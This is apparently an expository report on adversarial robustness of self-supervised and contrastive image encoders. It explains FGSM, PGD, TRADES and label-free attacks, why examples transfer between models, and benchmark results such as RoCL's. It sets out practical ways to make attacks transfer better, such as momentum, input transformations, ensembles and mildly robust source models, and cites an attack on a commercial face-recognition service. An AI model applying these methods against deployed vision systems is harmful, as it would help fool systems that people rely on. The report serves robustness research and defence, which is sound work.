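# How well self-supervised and contrastive representations resist adversarial attacks transferred from other models

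## Background: transferred attacks, self-supervised encoders and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. For example, a classifier that labels a photograph "cat" may label the altered copy "truck". To compute the alteration, an attacker usually needs access to a model's internals. That model can be different from the one under attack, because an adversarial example computed on one network often fools another network the attacker has never seen. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the example on one model, called the source model, and uses it unchanged against another, called the target model.

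Most research on defences has focused on classifiers trained on labelled images. Many image systems now start from an encoder, a network that maps an image to a list of numbers called a feature vector. Encoders can learn from unlabelled images through self-supervised learning, which includes a large family of contrastive methods. This report covers how well self-supervised encoders resist transferred attacks, and how they compare with classifiers that researchers have hardened using labels.

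### The perturbation budget

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define an adversarial example for an input x with label y as a point x′ that is "imperceptibly similar" to x but receives a label other than y. Nobody has a good way to measure imperceptibility, so most papers put a bound in its place. The usual bound is on the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image:

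$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. A digital image stores each pixel as three values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, and a budget of 8/255 means that each value can change by at most 8 in either direction. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 0.031, while others keep the original scale and write 8.

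The bound limits how far each value can move, but not how many values can move. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, the attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once. The other common budget, 16/255, is twice as large, and robustness figures at the two budgets are not comparable. Robustness tests become meaningless when the budget is too large. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

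### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and the trained weights, and can directly compute whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it gives the worst outcome a defence has to withstand.

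A black-box attacker, who does not know the target model's internals, can either query the target or transfer an attack from another model. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different inputs and uses the returned confidence scores, or only the final labels, to search for an input that causes an error. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and hopes that the result also works on the target.

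Some early transfer attacks combined the two routes by querying the target to train the substitute. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) studied an attacker who never queries the target and has no large training set. They trained small image-reconstruction networks on at most 20 pictures each and used these networks to compute adversarial examples, which reduced a commercial celebrity-recognition service's accuracy from 100% to 15.40%. This shows that transfer without queries can work on a deployed system, but not how well it works at the usual budget of 8/255, because their budget for faces was about three times larger, at 0.1 (about 25/255).

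A grey-box attacker falls between these two extremes and knows part of the target. Arakelyan and colleagues' grey-box attacker knows at least the pre-trained encoder (which they call the "backbone") that the target's owner started from, and may also know the dataset or the tuning method. This situation is common with self-supervised encoders. Training a good one takes so much data and computation that most developers download a public encoder and adapt it, and the attacker can download the same file.

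Papers use these terms loosely. Many experiments described as black-box use source and target models with the same architecture and training set, which differ only in how their weights were produced. NIST's definitions class an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters as grey-box. The transfer rates reported in such experiments therefore somewhat overstate how well an attack would work if the attacker had to guess the architecture and training data.

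### Training an encoder without labels

Most work on robust contrastive learning builds on SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Each training step takes a batch of N unlabelled images and makes two views of each by randomly cropping the image and resizing the crop to the original dimensions, then randomly distorting the colours, then randomly blurring the result. The encoder f turns each of the 2N views into a feature vector h. In the main experiments, f is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and h has 2,048 entries. A small second network, the projection head g, compresses h into a vector z of 128 entries, and the loss applies to z.

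Two views of the same image form a positive pair. For either member of the pair, the 2(N − 1) views of other images in the batch act as negatives. The contrastive loss for a positive pair (i, j) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The fraction is easiest to read as a probability. Suppose the network had to pick out, from all the other views in the batch, the one that came from the same image as view i; the fraction is the probability it gives to the right answer. The loss falls when the two views of one image move closer together in feature space, and also when views of different images move apart. With the default batch of 4,096 images, each view has 8,190 negatives. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent,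 and a close relative goes by the name InfoNCE.

The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the nearest negatives. Each negative's weight is proportional to exp(sim/τ). If two negatives have similarities 0.5 and 0.3 to view i, the nearer one counts about 1.5 times as much as the other at τ = 0.5, and about 7.4 times as much at τ = 0.1. Training at a low temperature therefore focuses mostly on separating images that look alike.

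After training, the projection head is discarded and only the encoder f is kept. What f learns depends heavily on the random variants. Colour distortion matters because crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network trained on crops alone could match partners by colour and learn little else. Cropping, recolouring and blurring teach the encoder to ignore certain changes, but none of them resembles a change chosen pixel by pixel to do the most damage.

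Other methods reach an encoder by different means:

- Momentum contrast, or MoCo, from He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, keeps the contrastive loss but draws its negatives from a queue of features from earlier batches. A second encoder, whose weights are a slow moving average of the first one's, computes those features, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size.
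- DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, has no negatives. It trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output on a different view of the same image, and the teacher is itself a moving average of the student. Its successor DINOv2, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes it, also hides some patches of the image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's features there.
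- The masked autoencoder, or MAE, from He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hides 75% of an image's patches and trains an encoder and a decoder to fill in the missing pixels. Only the encoder survives training.

SimCLR, MoCo, DINO and MAE are all self-supervised, but only SimCLR and MoCo are contrastive. A finding about one method may not hold for the others.

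### From encoder to classifier

An encoder outputs features, not labels, so it cannot misclassify anything until someone adds a classifier, often called a head. There are two standard ways to do this. A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on its features. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues to adjust them. Both methods use labelled images, so "without labels" describes only how the encoder was pre-trained.

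He and colleagues report that the same MAE encoder reaches 73.5% accuracy with a linear probe and 84.9% with fine-tuning on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Caron and colleagues report that, with either procedure, changing settings such as the learning rate can produce large differences between runs.

Robustness also depends on the head. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) trained an encoder to resist attacks without using labels, then tested it with two linear heads. Under a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 40.27% with a head trained on clean images and 47.69% with a head trained on adversarial ones. The measured robustness of a representation therefore always describes the encoder and head together, and two papers that use different heads can both be right even if they report different robustness for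 the same encoder.

Kim and colleagues also tested an ordinary SimCLR encoder with a linear probe. It classified 91.25% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.63% under the white-box attack at 8/255. A network with the same architecture, trained with labels in the usual way, fell from 92.82% to zero. Training the encoder without labels gives essentially no protection against an attacker who can see the whole model. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones, and these figures don't show whether the two kinds of training would differ against them.

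### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem, and this form of supervised adversarial training, AT for short, is the usual baseline:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D for the distribution of labelled images and L for the classification loss. The inner maximisation attacks the current model by searching for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises its loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even on the attacked image. In practice, each training step attacks the current batch and then updates the weights on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10, so each update needed roughly eight gradient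 computations where ordinary training needs one. Their network's accuracy on unperturbed images was also lower, at 87.3% with AT compared with 95.2% with ordinary training.

They then attacked the adversarially trained network from several sources. The table includes only results for their seven-step attack with a budget of 8/255, so only the source differs between rows.

| Source model | Accuracy of the AT target |
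|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also with AT | 64.2% |
| The same network with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Examples from the ordinarily trained source lowered the target's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and examples from the AT source lowered it by 23. (A longer white-box attack of 20 steps brought accuracy down to 45.8%.) An accuracy under transferred attack means very little unless one knows which source produced the examples. Anyone shown only the last row would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. A comparison between two defences is therefore fair only if both face sources of similar strength. Even then, the figure is an average over many images, and Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it almost impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example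 will transfer to an unseen model.

The best-known variant of AT is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues designed to balance clean accuracy against robustness by penalising the gap between a model's predictions for clean and perturbed inputs. Some papers, including one by Kim and colleagues, use "TRADES attacks" to mean adversarial examples computed on a TRADES-trained model with an ordinary attack algorithm and then tested on a different model. The term causes some confusion because TRADES is a defence and has no attack algorithm of its own.

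Both methods need class labels. AT uses them in the attack, where the perturbation maximises a loss that depends on the label y, and TRADES uses them in the term that keeps the model accurate. Kim and colleagues asked whether labels are necessary at all, and replaced the label-based loss with the contrastive loss, so that the attack pushes an image's features away from those of another view of the same image.

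Training an encoder without class labels might make it harder to fool with adversarial examples made on other models. Its features may differ from those of a source model trained with labels, so a perturbation tuned to the source's features might not work on it. However, NIST reviews several studies which found that different models learn intersecting decision boundaries, so the same perturbation may push an image across more than one of them.

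## How an attack is made on the source model

To attack the source model, the attacker chooses an objective, usually a measure of the error in the model's output, and searches within the perturbation budget for the change to the input that increases this objective most. The search procedure is nearly always the same. The objective determines whether the attacker needs labels, a classifier or only an encoder.

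### FGSM and PGD

The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and about 2.3 when it is 10%. If the attacker raises the loss far enough, the classifier gives another label the highest probability.

To find out which changes raise it, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives how quickly the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

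$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attack takes an image x, its correct label y and the source classifier, and returns one altered image. With a perturbation of 8/255, a red value of 120 becomes 128 if its gradient entry is positive and 112 if it is negative.

FGSM relies on the slope staying the same over the whole step, which is only roughly true of a neural network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

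$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the original red value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, say 117. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 119, 121 and so on up to 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128.

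The step size and number of steps vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues, who developed TRADES, tested their CIFAR-10 models with 20 steps of size 0.003 at a budget of 0.031. They call this attack FGSM²⁰, but it is the same as 20-step PGD.

The attacks above are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack uses the same steps to lower the loss for a particular wrong label. In both cases, PGD continues after the source's prediction changes, which helps transfer because an example just past the source's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, therefore used attacks that make the source as confidently wrong as the budget allows.

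Cross-entropy is only defined for a classifier, so an attacker whose source model is a self-supervised encoder must first train a classification head on labelled images, then compute the gradient through both the head and the encoder.

### The TRADES objective

The TRADES penalty on the gap between clean and perturbed predictions is a second term in the training loss. Zhang and colleagues wrote it for a general family of losses, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) spells it out with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For labelled images, the objective is

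$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x') \,\|\, p(x)\big) \Big]$$

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for x. The KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are identical:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x') \,\|\, p(x)\big) = \sum_c p_c(x') \log \frac{p_c(x')}{p_c(x)}$$

If a two-class classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean photograph and 0.6 on the perturbed one, the divergence is 0.31. If "cat" is correct, the first term is 0.11, so the total is 0.42 with β = 1 and 1.97 with β = 6. A larger β penalizes differences between the predictions more heavily. Zhang and colleagues, who write β as 1/λ, measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As β increased from 0.1 to 5, accuracy under a white-box attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean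 accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

The inner maximisation is PGD with the divergence in place of cross-entropy, so it needs a classifier but no label. The two predictions are identical at the clean image, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the first step would have no direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin by adding a very small amount of random noise to the image.

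In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES models in transfer experiments both as hardened targets and as sources. All their CIFAR-10 networks used the WRN-34-10 architecture, and they ran the same 20-step PGD attack as above.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Under attack from an ordinary source | Under attack from a hardened source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.49% | 84.39% | 66.00% (TRADES source) |
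| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 87.60% | 70.14% (AT source) |

The TRADES model was more accurate than the AT model under both kinds of attack, by 3.2 and 4.1 points. Most of that lead came from its accuracy on clean images, which was already 3.2 points higher. Attacks from the ordinary source lowered each target's accuracy by about one point, while attacks from the hardened sources lowered it by 19.5 points for AT and 18.5 for TRADES. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that TRADES models produce stronger attacks than AT models. Their experiment can't establish this, because neither target was tested against both hardened sources. The AT target may have been slightly easier to fool.

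This test used the version of TRADES with β = 1. The version with β = 6 is less accurate on clean images (84.9%) but more robust to a white-box attack (56.6%, compared with 49.1% for β = 1), so the table doesn't show how well the most robust TRADES model resists transfer. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions and let attackers see only the defending models' predicted labels.

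### Attacks that need no labels

The label-free attack that Kim and colleagues built on the contrastive loss is called an instance-wise attack. The attacker takes two views of an image, v and v⁺, and a set V⁻ of views of other images, then perturbs v:

$$v_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(v_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{v_t} \ell_{\mathrm{con}}(v_t, v^+, V^-)\big)\Big)$$

The attack uses the same steps and projection as PGD and produces a view that the encoder no longer matches with the other view of the same image. It needs the encoder, the projection head used in contrastive training and a batch of other images, but no labels or classifier.

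A mismatch of this kind doesn't always change the class a classifier predicts, because the attack may raise the contrastive loss by pushing a photograph of one cat towards a photograph of another. Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments*, tried to correct for this by grouping images with similar features into clusters and using each cluster as a rough substitute for a class. They pair each view with a randomly chosen partner. If the two belong to the same cluster, the attack raises the contrastive loss to push them apart. If they belong to different clusters, it lowers the loss to pull them together. The perturbation is then more likely to move an image into a different class, if the clusters resemble the classes.

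A feature-distance attack is simpler, since it only pushes the image's features away from where they started:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; d\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)$$

Here f is the encoder and d is any measure of distance, such as the squared difference between the two feature vectors. The attack takes one image and the encoder as inputs. As in TRADES, the distance is zero at the clean image, so the attacker has to start from a random point nearby. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used a targeted form, which moves one image's features as close as possible to those of a different image.

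Kim and colleagues generated the attacks in adversarial training with each of four losses and measured how robust the resulting encoder was. Under a white-box attack at 8/255, accuracy was 40.3% with the contrastive loss, 40.1% with the squared difference and 9.3% with cosine similarity. Clean accuracy was higher with the squared difference (88.4%) than with the contrastive loss (83.7%). They describe the contrastive loss as the most effective of the four, but its advantage over the squared difference at this budget is negligible. These figures measure how useful each attack is for training, which may differ from how well it transfers.

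| Attack objective | Labels | Classifier | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (FGSM, PGD) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| KL divergence (inside TRADES) | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Contrastive loss (instance-wise) | No | No | Projection head, other images |
| Feature distance | No | No | Nothing beyond the encoder |

### Why an example made on one model fools another

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with a first-order estimate, which treats the target's loss as a straight slope near the clean image. Write a for the gradient of the source's loss and b for the gradient of the target's loss, both taken at the clean image. A small perturbation δ then raises the target's loss by about δ · b. If the attacker uses FGSM on the source, δ is ε sign(a), and the rise is

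$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(a) \cdot b$$

An attacker who could see the target would use the signs of b instead. Every term in the product would then be positive, and the rise would reach its maximum:

$$\Delta L_{\max} \approx \epsilon \sum_i |b_i|$$

Consider an image with four pixel values, a source gradient of (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and a target gradient of (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1). The signs of the source gradient are (+, −, +, +). Their dot product with the target gradient is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the white-box maximum is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. So 56% of the first-order effect transfers, even though the two gradients have opposite signs for two of the four values, because their signs match for the first value, where the target gradient is largest.

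A target can resist such an attack by having a small gradient or one that is poorly aligned with the source's. If every entry of the target gradient above were half as large, the same share of the effect would transfer, but the loss would rise by only 0.25ε instead of 0.5ε. If the target gradient were instead (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1), its dot product with the source's signs would be 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, so the transferred attack would have no first-order effect. A white-box attack on this target could still raise the loss by up to 1.0ε, slightly more than on the original target.

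Small gradients protect a target from any source, but alignment depends on the pair of models, so a target that is poorly aligned with one source may be well aligned with another. Kim and colleagues showed that an ordinary SimCLR encoder with a linear probe has almost no white-box robustness. If such an encoder resists attacks from label-trained classifiers, the likely reason is poor alignment, which an attacker could get around by using a self-supervised source.

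When the budget limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation instead of the largest change, the share that transfers is exactly the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$R = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2 \, \|b\|_2}$$

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on small models that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained the source and target models on different images, and compared strongly regularised models, which have smoother and simpler decision functions, with weakly regularised ones. Within each type of model, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and was harder to attack. When the source and target were better aligned, their adversarial perturbations were more similar, and transferred attacks came closer to the strength of white-box attacks. Tests on Android malware detection gave broadly the same results.

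Strongly regularised models also made better sources on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to a third factor, the variability of the source's loss. If retraining the source on a fresh sample of similar images would change its loss a lot, PGD may climb to a peak that exists only in that source, and a smoother model has fewer such peaks.

For large networks, the estimate is accurate only where the loss is nearly linear, and a rise in loss changes the label only if it is large enough to overcome the target's confidence. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes between different learning algorithms. In their digit test, the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest model to attack. A smaller gradient in a contrastive encoder than in a supervised classifier is therefore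 weak evidence that the encoder is more robust.

### Momentum, random transformations and ensembles

Plain PGD often transfers poorly because it follows every detail of the source model's gradient, including those that no other model shares. Most techniques for improving transferability average several gradients, in the hope that the shared part remains and the rest cancels out.

Momentum averages over steps. The attacker keeps a running total m of the gradients so far and moves along its sign:

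$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and at μ = 1 they never do. An unusual gradient at one step then has little influence on the direction of the attack. With random input transformations, the attacker slightly shifts, rotates or resizes the image before computing each gradient. This averages the attack over versions of the image, so a perturbation that works only at one exact alignment of pixels has little advantage. Springer and colleagues combined both techniques with a third, which blurs the gradient so that neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

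The choice of attack can greatly affect how often adversarial examples transfer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source to attack three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and only images that every model had classified correctly. Plain PGD fooled the targets on 6.2% of images on average, while OPS, an attack based on input transformations, fooled them on 71.9%. A target may therefore seem to resist transferred PGD only because the attack is weak. Both attacks fooled the source almost every time, so success on the source is a poor guide to transfer.

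Attackers can also average over several source models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, reports results for examples made on four convolutional networks at once. The basic ensemble attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the four sources and an average of 54% of the time on four other ordinary models. Its success rate was 32% on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and 43% on an adversarially trained model. The benchmark's overall average of 66.8% includes the four sources, which makes transfer look easier than it was. The paper recommends testing on convolutional networks, transformers and defended models.

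### Robust models as sources

Training the source differently can help as much as improving the attack. Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that hardened sources did far more damage to hardened targets than ordinary sources did. Springer and colleagues found that the amount of hardening matters too. They used a series of ResNet-50 sources to make targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an attack budget of 16/255. Each source was adversarially trained to resist perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length, where 0 means ordinary training and 0.1 means very mild hardening. The table shows the share of images that each target assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

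| Target | Ordinary source | Source hardened to 0.1 | Source hardened to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (convolutional) | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (image-text encoder) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Mild adversarial training of the source model made attacks more successful against every target. Further training reduced success against the convolutional networks but still helped against the transformers. When the targets were also adversarially trained, attacks made on ordinary source models hardly transferred, and success rose as the source became more robust.

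Springer and colleagues use the features each model relies on to explain why attacks transfer best from slightly robust source models. Ordinary networks rely partly on fragile patterns that a small perturbation can change, and many of these patterns differ between networks. A slightly robust source doesn't use the most fragile ones, so the attack has to change patterns that most networks use. A very robust source uses so few fragile patterns that the attack leaves much of what an ordinary target relies on unchanged.

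They checked this with the targeted feature-distance attack, perturbing images until their features in the source model resembled those of a chosen picture, then measuring the resemblance in the target model. For VGG16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a source hardened to 0.1, and 0.33 with one hardened to 5. The attack results for convolutional targets rise and fall in the same way, which supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

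CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions instead of from class labels, seemed almost immune to attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 but was clearly vulnerable to attacks made on a robust one. Its architecture may also explain its resistance to the ordinary ResNet-50's attacks, since CLIP is a transformer and the ViT trained with labels resisted them nearly as well.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation based more directly on the gradient estimate. They argue that adversarial training has two opposing effects on a source model. It makes the loss smoother, so the gradient changes less from point to point and the attack is less likely to follow local irregularities. It also makes the source's gradient less similar to that of an ordinary target. A small amount of adversarial training produces most of the gain in smoothness, while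 similarity keeps falling as the amount increases, so transfer improves at first and then gets worse. They measured both trends directly, but their explanation for the fall in similarity, that adversarial examples shift the training data away from natural images, is more speculative.

Like adversarial training, sharpness-aware minimisation can make the source smoother, because it favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time. The rate rose to 87.8% when the source had adversarial training and to 97.5% when it was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. Training the source with strong data augmentation lowered the rate to 19.5% for CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and to 63.9% for Cutout, which blanks out part of the image.

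These results make training objectives harder to compare, because contrastive methods depend on heavy augmentation, although of a different kind, and supervised classifiers often use less. If attacks from a contrastive source transfer poorly to a supervised target, the difference in augmentation may be partly responsible.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) ran a larger test in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, then chose four small ones as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, using momentum and gradients averaged over darker copies of each image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

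| Source | Ordinary targets | AT targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| AT | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Switching from ordinary to AT sources alone lowers the AT targets' accuracy by 35 points. These targets are more accurate than the ordinary targets against ordinary sources, but less accurate against AT sources. Part of their shortfall against AT sources may come from lower accuracy on clean images, because the figures include images that a target would have misclassified without an attack. That can't explain the 35-point drop, since both kinds of source attacked the same targets.

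However, a more robust model isn't always a better source. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness and compares how well attacks made on them transfer. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. Because all 68 models were defended, there could still be a large gap between undefended and defended sources. But an evaluator can't find the strongest source simply by picking the most robust model available.

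The budget also affects the size of the gap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two versions of a ResNet-50 to attack a VGG16 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured how often the attack succeeded.

| Budget | Ordinary source | AT source |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| 8/255 | 28.7% | 52.1% |
| 16/255 | 61.7% | 96.5% |

The AT source is only slightly better at 4/255 but much better at the two larger budgets. Wang and colleagues argue that results at 16/255 overstate how much models have in common, because a perturbation that large can damage the picture enough to confuse any classifier. At that budget, plain PGD from a robust Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled ordinary targets 78.5% of the time. At 4/255, attacks between four robust classifiers succeeded on only 5.8% of images on average, compared with 30.2% when each model was attacked directly. Attacks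 at 4/255 rarely transferred even between two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one robust. PGD examples from the ordinary one succeeded on 0.4% of images, and examples from the robust one on 5.6%.

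## Adversarial training of encoders without labels

Other ordinary self-supervised encoders fail under white-box attacks, as SimCLR does. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for seven such encoders, including DINO and MoCo v3, and none kept more than 0.03% accuracy under one setting of PGD. Changing how training cuts up each image doesn't help much. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) tested EMP-SSL, which learns from many patches of an image instead of two crops, and found it vulnerable to PGD in much the same way as SimCLR.

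Kim and colleagues built robust contrastive learning (RoCL), a training method based on their instance-wise attack, to harden an encoder without labels. Most later methods keep this idea and change one or two of its parts.

### RoCL step by step

Each training step of RoCL does the following:

1. It makes two random views, v and v⁺, of every image in a batch of 512, using SimCLR's crops, flips and colour changes.
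2. It runs the instance-wise attack on v for seven steps with a budget of 8/255. This gives a perturbed view, v^adv.
3. It computes the contrastive loss for v with two positives instead of one: the other clean view v⁺ and the perturbed view v^adv.
4. It adds a small regularising term, which is a second contrastive loss with v^adv in the place of v and v⁺ as the only positive.
5. It updates the encoder and the projection head to lower the total.

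The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\mathrm{con}}\big(v, \{v^+, v^{\mathrm{adv}}\}, V^-\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{con}}\big(v^{\mathrm{adv}}, \{v^+\}, V^-\big)$$

where V⁻ is the set of views of other images. With a set P of positives, the contrastive loss adds them up inside the logarithm:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{con}}(v, P, V^-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v, z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v, z_p)/\tau} + \sum_{n \in V^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v, z_n)/\tau}}$$

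This sum makes the loss pull harder on whichever positive is already closer to v. RoCL uses a temperature of 0.5, so if v⁺ has a similarity of 0.9 and v^adv a similarity of 0.3, the pull on v⁺ is about 3.3 times as strong, even though v^adv is the one that should move. The extra term partly offsets this, because v^adv doesn't compete with another positive there.

Kim and colleagues set λ to 1/256. In shorter training runs, the exact value had little effect, and accuracy under PGD stayed between 35.1% and 38.1% as λ varied from 1/16 to 1/512. Changing which view the extra term compared with v^adv had a larger effect. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 36.7% to 30.0% when the term used v, the view v^adv was made from, instead of v⁺.

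After 1,000 passes through the training images, Kim and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features, using either clean or attacked images. They call the version with attacked images robust linear evaluation, and make those images with ten steps of PGD through the encoder and classifier together. The encoder is the same in both versions, but a classifier trained on attacked images can learn to give less weight to the features that attacks change most. Robust linear evaluation therefore needs labelled attacked images, though only to train the last layer.

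### White-box results under PGD

The table shows Kim and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the hardened models trained with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| RoCL, clean-trained head | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| RoCL, robust linear evaluation | 80.43% | 47.69% | 15.53% |
| AT | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% |
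| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 22.55% |

The robust linear evaluation row is the fairer comparison with AT and TRADES, because both train every layer, including the last, on attacked images. At 8/255, RoCL with robust linear evaluation is 3.2 points above AT and nearly level with TRADES, and it is more accurate than TRADES on clean images.

Elsewhere in the same experiments, RoCL trails TRADES instead of tying with it. At 16/255, TRADES leads by 7 points. On a ResNet-50 at 8/255, TRADES reaches 53.49% and AT 46.76%, while RoCL with robust linear evaluation reaches 45.33%, lower than its score on the smaller network.

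### AutoAttack

Kim and colleagues tested whether longer PGD attacks would further reduce the accuracy of RoCL with a clean-trained head. Accuracy was 40.27% after 20 steps, 39.80% after 40 and 39.74% after 100. This plateau suggests that PGD had found the worst case, but an attack can also get stuck before finding it.

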